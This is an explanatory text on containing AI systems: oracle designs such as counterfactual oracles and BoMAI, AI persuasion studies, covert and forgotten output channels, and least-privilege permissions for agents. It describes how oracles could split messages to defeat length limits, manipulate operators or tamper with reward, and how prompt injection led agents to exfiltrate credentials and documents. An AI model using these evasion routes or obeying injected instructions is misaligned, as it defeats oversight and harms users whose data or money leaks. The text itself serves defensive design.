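Splitting a question between two oracles can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when somebody reads the whole. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend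 questions that people can split into parts, with answers they can verify one part at a time.

### What a bit count limits

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. One answer from a list of 16 carries at most 4 bits, because four such choices are enough to pick one of 16 options (2<sup>4</sup> = 16). A thousand such answers carry at most 4,000 bits, or 500 characters at the usual eight bits each, which is enough for a paragraph of instructions or a short computer program.

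These figures are maximums. An oracle that gave the same answer nine times out of ten, and otherwise chose among the other 15 with equal probability, would convey only about 0.86 bits per answer on average. But a safety limit must allow for an oracle that uses the full 4 bits. It must also count everything the oracle can vary. If the oracle may decline to answer, it has 17 options, and if it can choose how long to wait, the delay carries information too.

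A cap on how much information a system's answers can carry does rule some things out. For example, nobody can get the blueprint of an unknown machine through a channel that carries one bit. However, the cap doesn't limit how much harm can follow from the information that passes.

Suppose the utility's chlorine pump fails overnight, and in the morning an operator asks the assistant whether the water is safe to drink. The assistant may answer only yes or no. If it wrongly answers yes, 8,000 people drink contaminated water. One bit is enough to cause this harm because the operator's question supplied all the detail and the operator could already open the supply.

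In symbols, let *L* be the list of answers, let *f*(*a*) be what the reader will do on receiving answer *a*, and let *h* measure the harm done. The worst that can happen is

max *h*(*f*(*a*)), taken over every *a* in *L*.

The number of bits in an answer determines only how many possible answers there are to consider. Even with a single bit, either of the two answers may lead to a disaster.

The formula also suggests how a short list of answers can help. If the manager fixes the response to each answer in advance, they can check whether each response would be acceptable even if the answer were wrong. "Flush the north main today" and "flush it on Thursday" might both pass, in which case even a malicious oracle could do no harm by choosing between them, but "open the supply" does not pass. Nobody can do this check with free text, because there are too many possible answers and the reader hasn't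 decided how to respond to most of them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that a yes-or-no answer would lead people to release an oracle. That seems right, but release is the only danger in their model, so a low-bandwidth oracle can meet their definition of safety and still give an answer that leads to a town being poisoned.

### The counterfactual oracle

Lists have a further weakness when the question is about the future. If investors hear an oracle's prediction that a share will rise, they may buy it and make the prediction true. An oracle with some freedom in its answers could earn its reward by choosing a self-fulfilling prediction.

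Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, deals with this by giving the system no reward for influencing readers. Its answers can be any length, but the question must concern a quantity that somebody can measure later, such as the amount of water the town will use on Saturday.

1. The oracle gives its answer, but nobody looks at it yet.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. Erasures are rare, say one question in 100.
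3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until Saturday, measures the water used and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

The reward must be one that the oracle maximizes by giving its honest expectation. Statisticians call such a reward a *proper scoring rule*. A common one is −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. Suppose the town is equally likely to use 1 or 2 million litres. An answer of 1.5 is always wrong by 0.5, so it scores −0.25. An answer of 1 or 2 scores either 0 or −1, for an average of −0.5. The best answer is the average, 1.5.

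Let *E* stand for an erasure. Since the oracle gets nothing in any other case, its expected reward is

P(*E*) × (the average of −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup> when *E* happens).

The first factor is a constant. The second is largest when *o* is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Because nobody reads it in that case, *o* cannot influence *F*. An answer that tricked its readers into releasing the oracle would not increase the reward, which is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

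Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased, the company earned a fixed amount. When it was published, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the predicted profit, as if the forecast had attracted investors. For example, a company due to earn 6, with a published forecast of 6, earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. As the network trained, its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast.

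If the network's reward had depended on published forecasts, its best forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since publishing it would have led to an outcome of 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The design prevents the network from being rewarded for such self-fulfilling forecasts.

The counterfactual answer is the useful one for warnings. An operator who asks how high the tank will rise tonight wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, so that they can intervene. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model that the machine uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

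The original design has some demanding conditions. The oracle must have no way to manipulate the automatic scorer. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, or the first may base its answer on a world in which they read the second's. They must also carry out whatever the question asks about, so if they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test it even when they never see the answer. The network learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 100 is erased, ten thousand questions produce about a hundred training examples.

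These conditions exclude most requests for inventions, the kind of request that worried Yudkowsky and Soares in the case of Alice. If nobody reads a design, nobody builds it, so it can be scored only if a computer can test it without human help. The argument also assumes that the oracle maximizes the reward its designers specify. Armstrong and O'Rourke build this assumption into their model, but it would need separate evidence for any actual system.

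### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which was intended to be more general than a forecaster. It could write arguments or propose research.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward for the current episode. Anything it might persuade the operator to do outside would happen after the last reward, so gaining power there would not increase that reward. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from them, and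 these episodes become rare.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might get something slightly wrong. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, BoMAI's experience fits this theory as well as the true one. BoMAI would then have a reason to trick the operator into arranging for someone to tamper with the cell later.

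Their solution is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to simulate an episode. The initial weight of a theory is proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is the number of memory cells the theory uses during the episode and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, a theory that needs ten more cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, other things being equal. A theory in which outside events affect the reward has to model the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more cells.

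Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the human mentor would. They also prove that as *β* approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a *benign* theory. Under a benign theory, an episode's rewards don't depend on anything BoMAI's actions cause outside.

The first result assumes that the true theory of the world is among those BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, BoMAI would have to consider something like every computable theory, which would make it far too impractical to run. The second result assumes that accurate but non-benign theories always need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more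 memory.

The proof also doesn't establish when "from some episode onwards" begins. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only the intuition that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still describes the design as impractical.

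Even if the containment works, the operator eventually leaves the room having read BoMAI's output. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI's reward favours convincing solutions, and favours correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a fault can return better informed and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less reassuring for a new way of treating a town's water, because people may discover the fault by falling ill.

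### How far text moves people

The sealed room relies heavily on the operator's judgement, so it matters how easily a machine can persuade a reader. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would be easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, but those concerns have not proved unfounded, at least for text.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The treatment conversations typically took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online panel members to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals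 of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
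| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

One part of the study almost directly tests a limit on output. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters vanished, probably because it could no longer present as many facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly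 associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

Limiting the length and speed of a machine's answers helps, but the machine is still as persuasive as a coached debating champion, never gets tired and can hold any number of conversations at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 percent. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect. The AI's effect in the policy conversations also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is only partly reassuring for an oracle,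 because an operator needs to be convinced for just a few minutes to open a valve.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

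The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. Although Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered a mention of basic income. But even among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to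 keep using it.

A covertly slanted oracle may still do harm. People go to an oracle with a question, so the subject has already come up. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues came closer to that situation by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topics and scales differ, so the comparison is rough. None of these experiments measured how often experts follow bad advice about their own work from a system they have learned to trust, which is what matters most for the water utility.

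### What a limit on answers has to specify

"It can only answer questions" is too vague to serve as a limit. A usable version has to settle at least five things.

The *format* of an answer is either a choice from a fixed list or free text. The list must cover every option, including silence, and the system should have no control over when its answer appears. Free text needs a limit on *length*, which should cover the size of each answer, the rate of output and the total over many answers. The total has to include every copy of the system that the same person consults, because two copies could otherwise split a message between them.

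The limit on *subject* should apply to answers as well as questions. Otherwise, an assistant that may discuss only pumps could slip in a remark about needing a bank connection, much as Velez's chatbot did with basic income. It also helps to favour questions whose answers somebody can check before relying on them.

The *reader* must be a person, because an oracle becomes an agent as soon as a program reads its answers and carries them out. The limit should also name which people may read the answers. Someone who understands waterworks is more likely to notice a bad recommendation. The limit should exclude anyone with the authority to reconnect the bank, because that person could widen the assistant's access after a single persuasive conversation.

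The limit on *use* is the hardest to enforce because it constrains people rather than the machine. It would list which decisions may rest on an answer alone and which need independent evidence, whether or not a person must also approve them. At the utility, an operator could rely on the assistant's answer about which day to flush a main. Before telling 8,000 people that the water is safe, the operator would have to test a sample, even if the assistant had been right 500 times in a row and the laboratory was an hour's drive away.

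## Finding every output channel

A limit on the chat window does nothing about information that leaves by another route. Suppose the manager lets the assistant answer only from a list of 16 options, but a technician also reads whatever text the model writes to the log file. The chat now carries at most 4 bits per answer, while the log can carry whole pages. For channels that work independently, the total is a sum:

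total capacity = *C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> + … + *C*<sub>*n*</sub>

The manager can't cap the total without first listing every output channel that adds to it. Computer scientists have struggled to write complete lists for more than fifty years.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. A firm might run a rented payroll program on its employees' salaries, for example, without wanting the program's owner to learn them. Operating systems could already stop a program from opening files it had no right to. It was much harder to stop it from passing on the data that the customer had given it. A program that works badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*, and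 sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read, then or later.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, with extra information encoded in them. Lampson's example is the bill, because the program's owner must get a copy.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information, include the program's effect on how busy a shared computer is.

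(Security researchers later stretched "covert channel" to include storage channels, as Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, explains.)

Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program can do little without help from the operating system. Lampson therefore let a confined program call other programs that the customer trusts, and required the customer to confine any others it calls. This rule is demanding for an AI agent that uses tools. If the utility's payment function sends text to an outside service that checks account numbers, that service and its own outputs belong on the list too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from allied countries, warns that tools may operate where an organization does not monitor them, so a faulty one could leak data without anyone noticing.

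Lampson had two requirements for blocking legitimate and covert channels. The first is *masking*, which means that the customer determines everything the program sends through them. This includes the bill, which the customer can calculate from published prices, leaving the program only to accept or refuse the job. The second is *enforcement*, which means that the supervisor, the part of the operating system that controls other programs, makes the confined program's effect on covert channels match the customer's specification. This may require slowing the program down.

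The utility could mask part of a payment by having the program copy the reference line from the invoice number, so that the model can't influence what the supplier reads there. But masking works only when the customer already knows what the output should be, and operators ask the assistant questions because they don't know the answers. Lampson didn't need to mask answers because, in his problem, results that go to the customer are harmless by definition, whereas an AI system can affect the world through its customer.

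### Why the list stays incomplete

Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that someone would have to list them all and block each one. He listed the six examples he could think of, but doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Early in his career, Millen proved mathematically that the core of an experimental secure operating system obeyed its access rules. Soon after, he heard the system's designer explain how one program could still signal to another through a resource they shared. The proof was correct, but the rules covered only access to stored data. Such rules also miss the information a program gets from an error message denying it access (Millen, 1987).

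Looking for faults doesn't help much either. A covert channel is typically a side effect of software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) trace the problem to shared resources, which also make computing efficient. Researchers built tools to search for channels automatically, but Millen recalls that these reported some channels that did not exist. The tools also needed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing.

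### How much a small channel can carry

The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can reliably carry in a given time. Lampson suggested capping the capacity of covert channels as a less burdensome alternative to closing them. In a 1975 passage that the Portland State University slides quote, the security researcher Steven Lipner similarly wrote that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

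If an AI system sends 10,000 replies a day and each carries one unintended bit, it leaks up to 1,250 bytes a day, enough for about 200 words of English. Noise reduces the leak but doesn't necessarily stop it. If one bit in ten arrives wrong at random, the capacity is still about 0.53 bits per reply, or 660 bytes a day. The capacity reaches zero only when half the bits arrive wrong at random, because the received bits then give no information about the ones sent.

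In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense set thresholds for covert channels in the Orange Book, its standard for secure computers. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* considers more than 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts less than 1 bit per second for most uses, but recommends being able to audit any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. The channel in the example, at 0.12 bits per second, would be acceptable for most uses but slightly above the auditing threshold.

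A rate means little without knowing what might leak, however. Millen asks how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at even one bit per second. The answer is less than nine minutes. At the much slower rate in the example, the times vary enormously:

| What leaks | Size | Time at 1,250 bytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 512 bits | 74 minutes |
| Page of text | 3,000 bytes | 2.4 days |
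| Small photograph | 1 megabyte | 2.2 years |
| A large AI model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 million years |

So a slow covert channel matters when the secret is short or when one signal at the right moment is enough, but it also needs a receiver. Covert channels are difficult to exploit, and for years nobody would say publicly whether anyone malicious had tried. Millen reports that Bob Morris finally answered "Yes" at a workshop. At the water utility, 200 replies a day would leak at most 25 bytes, and there is probably no receiver, so the manager should worry about the ordinary channels first.

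The last row of the table can work in a developer's favour. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes caps on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief could copy a terabyte in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second but would need more than eleven days at 1 megabyte per second, so the company would have more time to notice. Anthropic called its first caps preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

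### Outputs that designers forget

Designers easily overlook requests that only fetch data. To load a web page, an agent must send the site an address, which the site's owner can read later, so an agent allowed to read any website can also send messages to its owner. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can exploit this by tricking a model into requesting an address that contains private data. The request can happen in the background, so the user may not see it.

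A list of trusted sites doesn't fully prevent leaks through web addresses, because a trusted site may forward the request to another one. OpenAI instead lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found it on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to have indexed an address made up to carry one person's secrets. If the crawler hasn't found the address, the agent must try a different site or the user sees a warning. An agent can still leak a little information through its choice of public pages.

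*Stored memory* is an output that the system reads later. Lampson assumed that a confined program must keep nothing between runs, but AI companies now offer memory as a feature. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, warns that a malicious instruction in an agent's saved notes or files loads again every time the agent starts. Memory also weakens any limit that applies to one conversation at a time, because the system can leave itself a message for the next. *Shared files* can likewise carry messages between an agent and everyone else who opens them.

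*Text that other AI systems read* is also an output channel. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with hidden instructions to send login credentials outside the company. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. When staff shared the prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss it, somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up its contents.

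The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents have no write access to logs, which prevents an agent from deleting the record of what it did. But logs are still an output channel, because a useful log quotes the agent's requests, and the agent's words then reach the technician or program that reads it.

*Training data* can carry text much further into the future. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, warns that short-lived measurements such as pressures and flow rates may persist in a model that learns from them. Likewise, if an assistant's vendor trains on old conversations, a reply to an operator today could influence a future model.

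### The 2017 containment guidelines

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, tried to turn the old computer-security problem into guidance for AI laboratories. They saw containment as a way to test a possibly unsafe AI while researchers worked on making it safe, not as a permanent solution. They divided the work into seven subproblems:

1. *Threat modelling* asks what the AI might want and be able to do.
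2. The *security/usability trade-off* concerns how much inconvenience researchers will tolerate before they start to bypass the protections.
3. *Concrete mechanisms* are the barriers themselves, such as virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones.
4. *Sensitive information management* means keeping from the AI anything that would help it escape, such as manuals for its own hardware.
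5. *Human factors* include messages that reach untrained staff, who may not realize what plugging in a cable would do.
6. *Tripwires* shut the AI down if they detect suspicious behaviour.
7. *Graceful degradation* means using several different barriers, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

They also proposed three levels of containment. *Light* containment is convenient enough for researchers who don't expect a breakthrough, and includes firewalls and virtual machines. *Medium* containment is somewhat more burdensome, with measures such as using specialized hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. *Heavy* containment is for a superintelligence and needs strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it. One example is to allow only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffle them securely before anyone sees them.

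Disconnecting the computer from the internet is not enough in this scheme, because the AI could still tamper with its tests, its monitors or its own hardware. Babcock and colleagues also found that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major software-isolation product they examined.

Some of their assumptions no longer hold. They expected that researchers would control everything the AI learned from and that only a few carefully trained people would talk to it. Companies now train language models on vast amounts of public text, including material on psychology and computer security, and sell access to the public.

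### Network isolation in 2025 and 2026

Much of current practice would count as light containment on the 2017 scale. Engineers start by blocking every destination and then list the exceptions, so they don't have to identify each destination to block. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, a restricted area in which the agent runs commands, denies network access by default and lets the agent write only in its own workspace. Anthropic explains that both restrictions are necessary because without the network limit the agent could send out sensitive files, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

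A list of allowed destinations can still permit too much. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher reported that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the documents through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", since it permits everything the agent can do at that address. The repaired filter also checks that each request carries the user's own session credential. For the same reason, if the manager of the utility allows the bank's website, the entry on the list should name the permitted functions as well as the address.

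OpenAI's similar Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests to stop an attacker from collecting data. According to the help page that Willison (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Help*, malicious instructions can still reach ChatGPT and affect its answers.

For industrial equipment, CISA encourages designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system a lasting connection into it. The utility could copy its tank readings to a separate database and let the assistant read those. This works well for an assistant that only monitors the tank, but one that sets the pump's speed still needs some way to send commands into the control network.

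Isolating an AI system can also keep out the people trying to monitor it. Companies' security teams asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### The water utility's list

The manager can start with the purchase documents and wiring diagrams, but these show only the intended channels. A better test is to block all outgoing traffic in a trial and see what stops working. Anthropic found that capping its outgoing data forced it to learn how data was leaving. The manager should also ask the vendor about outside connections, since CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access.

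With its four functions reconnected, the assistant has at least 11 output channels. The manager can narrow most of them with little effort. Timing and computer load are harder to narrow, because any working computer takes time and uses resources that somebody may be able to measure.

| Channel | What can leave by it | Who or what receives it | A way to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Answers, refusals and silences | Operators | Limit format and length |
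| Shared mailbox | "Read" marks, and requests for images or links in emails | Colleagues and senders | Block automatic loading |
| Payments | Account, amount and reference line | The bank, suppliers and suppliers' AI agents | Copy the reference from the invoice |
| Balance checks | When and how often the assistant checks | The bank | Check on a fixed schedule |
| Pump commands | Speeds, and the record of past speeds | The controller, and anyone who sees the control screens | Accept only a number |
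| Log file | The model's text, requests and errors | Technicians and programs that scan logs | Stop the assistant from editing it, and label the model's text |
| Memory | Notes and past conversations | The assistant in later sessions | Erase it after each session |
| Connection to the model's vendor | Everything the model reads and writes | The vendor, and perhaps its future models | Forbid training on it by contract |
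| The vendor's bill | How much text the model processed | The vendor and the utility's accountant | Pay a flat fee |
| Backups | Copies of the log, memory and mailbox | Whoever restores them | Apply the same rules as to the originals |
| Timing and computer load | Delays, and demand on shared machines | Anyone who can measure them | Use a separate computer and release replies at set intervals |

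## Which software actions to permit

Several of the channels on the manager's list lead to software that acts on what it receives, and the manager must decide which requests that software may carry out. The usual starting point is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Giving a program only the permissions its task needs limits the damage when the program goes wrong, but doesn't make that less likely to happen.

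Organizations rarely manage to follow the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services in which users and programs used only 1 percent of their permissions. In another analysis, 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had more permissions than they needed.

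AI agents make the rule even harder to follow. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare them with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose depends on each request. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a similar site, that the work is done, the agent needs to open that page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs only to read, though it may also need to read another issue that 745 depends on. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task the agent might receive would allow more than almost any single task requires.

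Even a single known task may have no unique smallest set of permissions. To find a supplier's telephone number, the utility's assistant could search the address book or the mailbox. Permission for either is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds such ties in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, for 3.2 percent of Google tasks and 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services. Someone has to choose between the permissions, and here the address book is better because it exposes less.

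Permissions that a task doesn't need are easier to find. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the permissions that a coding agent's rule files request, one at a time, and runs the task again after each removal. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The manager could do the same during a trial month, although this would also flag as unnecessary a permission that the assistant needs only once a year.

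### Five levels

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies least privilege to agents at five levels.

The broadest control is the list of *visible tools*. An assistant summarizing an email doesn't need a payment function, so the program can leave it off the list. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat a tool's presence on the list as temporary authority to use it. In their system, a risky tool appears only when the task needs it and the necessary authorization, such as a confirmed recipient, is on record. Until then, a malicious instruction hidden in an email cannot trigger the tool, provided the software refuses calls to unlisted tools.

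Iyer and Babu tested this on their own benchmark, including runs with seven commercially hosted models, and it stopped all the hidden instructions aimed at tools that were not on the list. The protection failed when an attacker's text could forge the authorization, so "recipient confirmed" must come from a person or a trusted check, never from the text of an email. Once the tool is visible, this system does not prevent the agent from using it with the wrong account number.

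For a *single call*, the test is whether the current step needs the tool the agent has picked. A task may include making a payment, but the assistant does not need the payment tool while it is still checking whether the delivery arrived.

The *arguments* are the details the agent fills in, such as a recipient, an amount or a file name. For payments, this level matters most, because the same function can settle a bill or empty the account.

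The *data returned* is whatever the tool sends back to the model. If the assistant checks whether an account number matches the supplier's file, the tool can return only yes or no, so the model can't leak the rest of the file.

The last level is *authority passed to other agents*. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure that could easily happen at the utility. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in a mailbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through, and the bank sees nothing unusual. Security researchers call the finance agent a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The remedy is for agents to pass on the limits of a task along with the task itself.

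### What an access token leaves out

Many online services control access with a standard called OAuth. The service issues a *token*, a piece of data that software presents with each request. The token carries *scopes*, short labels such as `files.read`.

That scope lets the agent read files but doesn't record the purpose, so the same token works for summarizing a maintenance report and for searching the payroll. It also doesn't restrict which documents the agent may open, how many times, or who may receive the contents. The scope has no expiry of its own. The token usually expires at a set time, whether or not the task is finished, so it may remain valid for hours after the work is done or run out halfway through. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues note that `email.send` doesn't specify a recipient.

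According to Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connected to GitHub with one common kind of token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token that could read only that public repository would have prevented this, but it would be too narrow if the user next asked the assistant to fix a failing build.

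Broad labels for levels of access can also hide large differences. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses to which software can send requests) and one that reaches 355.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, improves on scopes by letting software ask for permission to carry out a specific transaction. For example, the utility's program could ask to pay a particular sum to a particular account. The extension provides a format for these details, but somebody still has to turn "pay the chlorine bill" into an account and a sum.

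### Tools that can do almost anything

Limits on arguments work well when each argument has a clear meaning, as in a function that takes an account number and an amount. A command-line tool takes a single argument, a line of text that the computer executes. An agent whose only tool is "run a command" can delete files, send messages, install software and write new programs. Searching the text for forbidden words doesn't help much, because many different commands can have the same effect. A rule that lets the agent run Python allows any program the agent can write in Python.

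A command can also mix permitted and unwanted work. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI planner that sometimes added work the user hadn't asked for. When a reviewer could only accept or refuse each command as a whole, the system completed the user's task in 16 of 30 such runs. When the planner had no tools and instead stated its goal to a trusted model, which made the tool calls, the system completed the task in 27 of 30, but this did not reduce unauthorized actions.

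Permissions are harder to write for an agent that uses a browser, because its actions are clicks and keystrokes. A click near the middle of the screen might open a help page or confirm a transfer. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it "non-sensical" to write rules at that level. They point to a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, which have a clearer meaning than the clicks that cause them. A request to a bank, for instance, may contain the account and the amount. But the system relies on website developers to describe what the requests do.

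A short tool list does little to limit an AI system if one of the tools is a command line or an unrestricted browser. The utility's manager can avoid this by giving the assistant a payment function and no browser.

### A rule for one payment

Suppose the manager has ordered chlorine for £1,840 from a regular supplier, and invoice 2291 arrives by email. The assistant needs permission to pay this invoice, which is much narrower than permission to make payments in general.

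| Part of the rule | Condition | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account in the utility's own supplier file | An email that announces "new bank details" |
| Maximum amount | £1,840, the price on the order | An inflated invoice |
| Matching invoice | Number 2291, with an order and a signed delivery note | A bill for goods that nobody ordered or received |
| Number of uses | One | Paying the same bill twice |
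| Expiry | 30 June | Misuse of a forgotten permission months later |

The rule's payee and maximum must come from the utility's records. If the program copied them from the email, a forger could choose both. Accounting software could create each rule when the manager approves an order and activate it when the delivery note arrives, so the manager wouldn't have to write rules by hand.

If the program that forwards payments enforces this rule, and the assistant can't change the records behind it, the worst the assistant can do with this permission is send £1,840 to a supplier that has delivered the chlorine. This is true however intelligent the assistant is. With a hundred such permissions, the assistant could still drain the account, so the manager also needs to limit the total.

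### Progent

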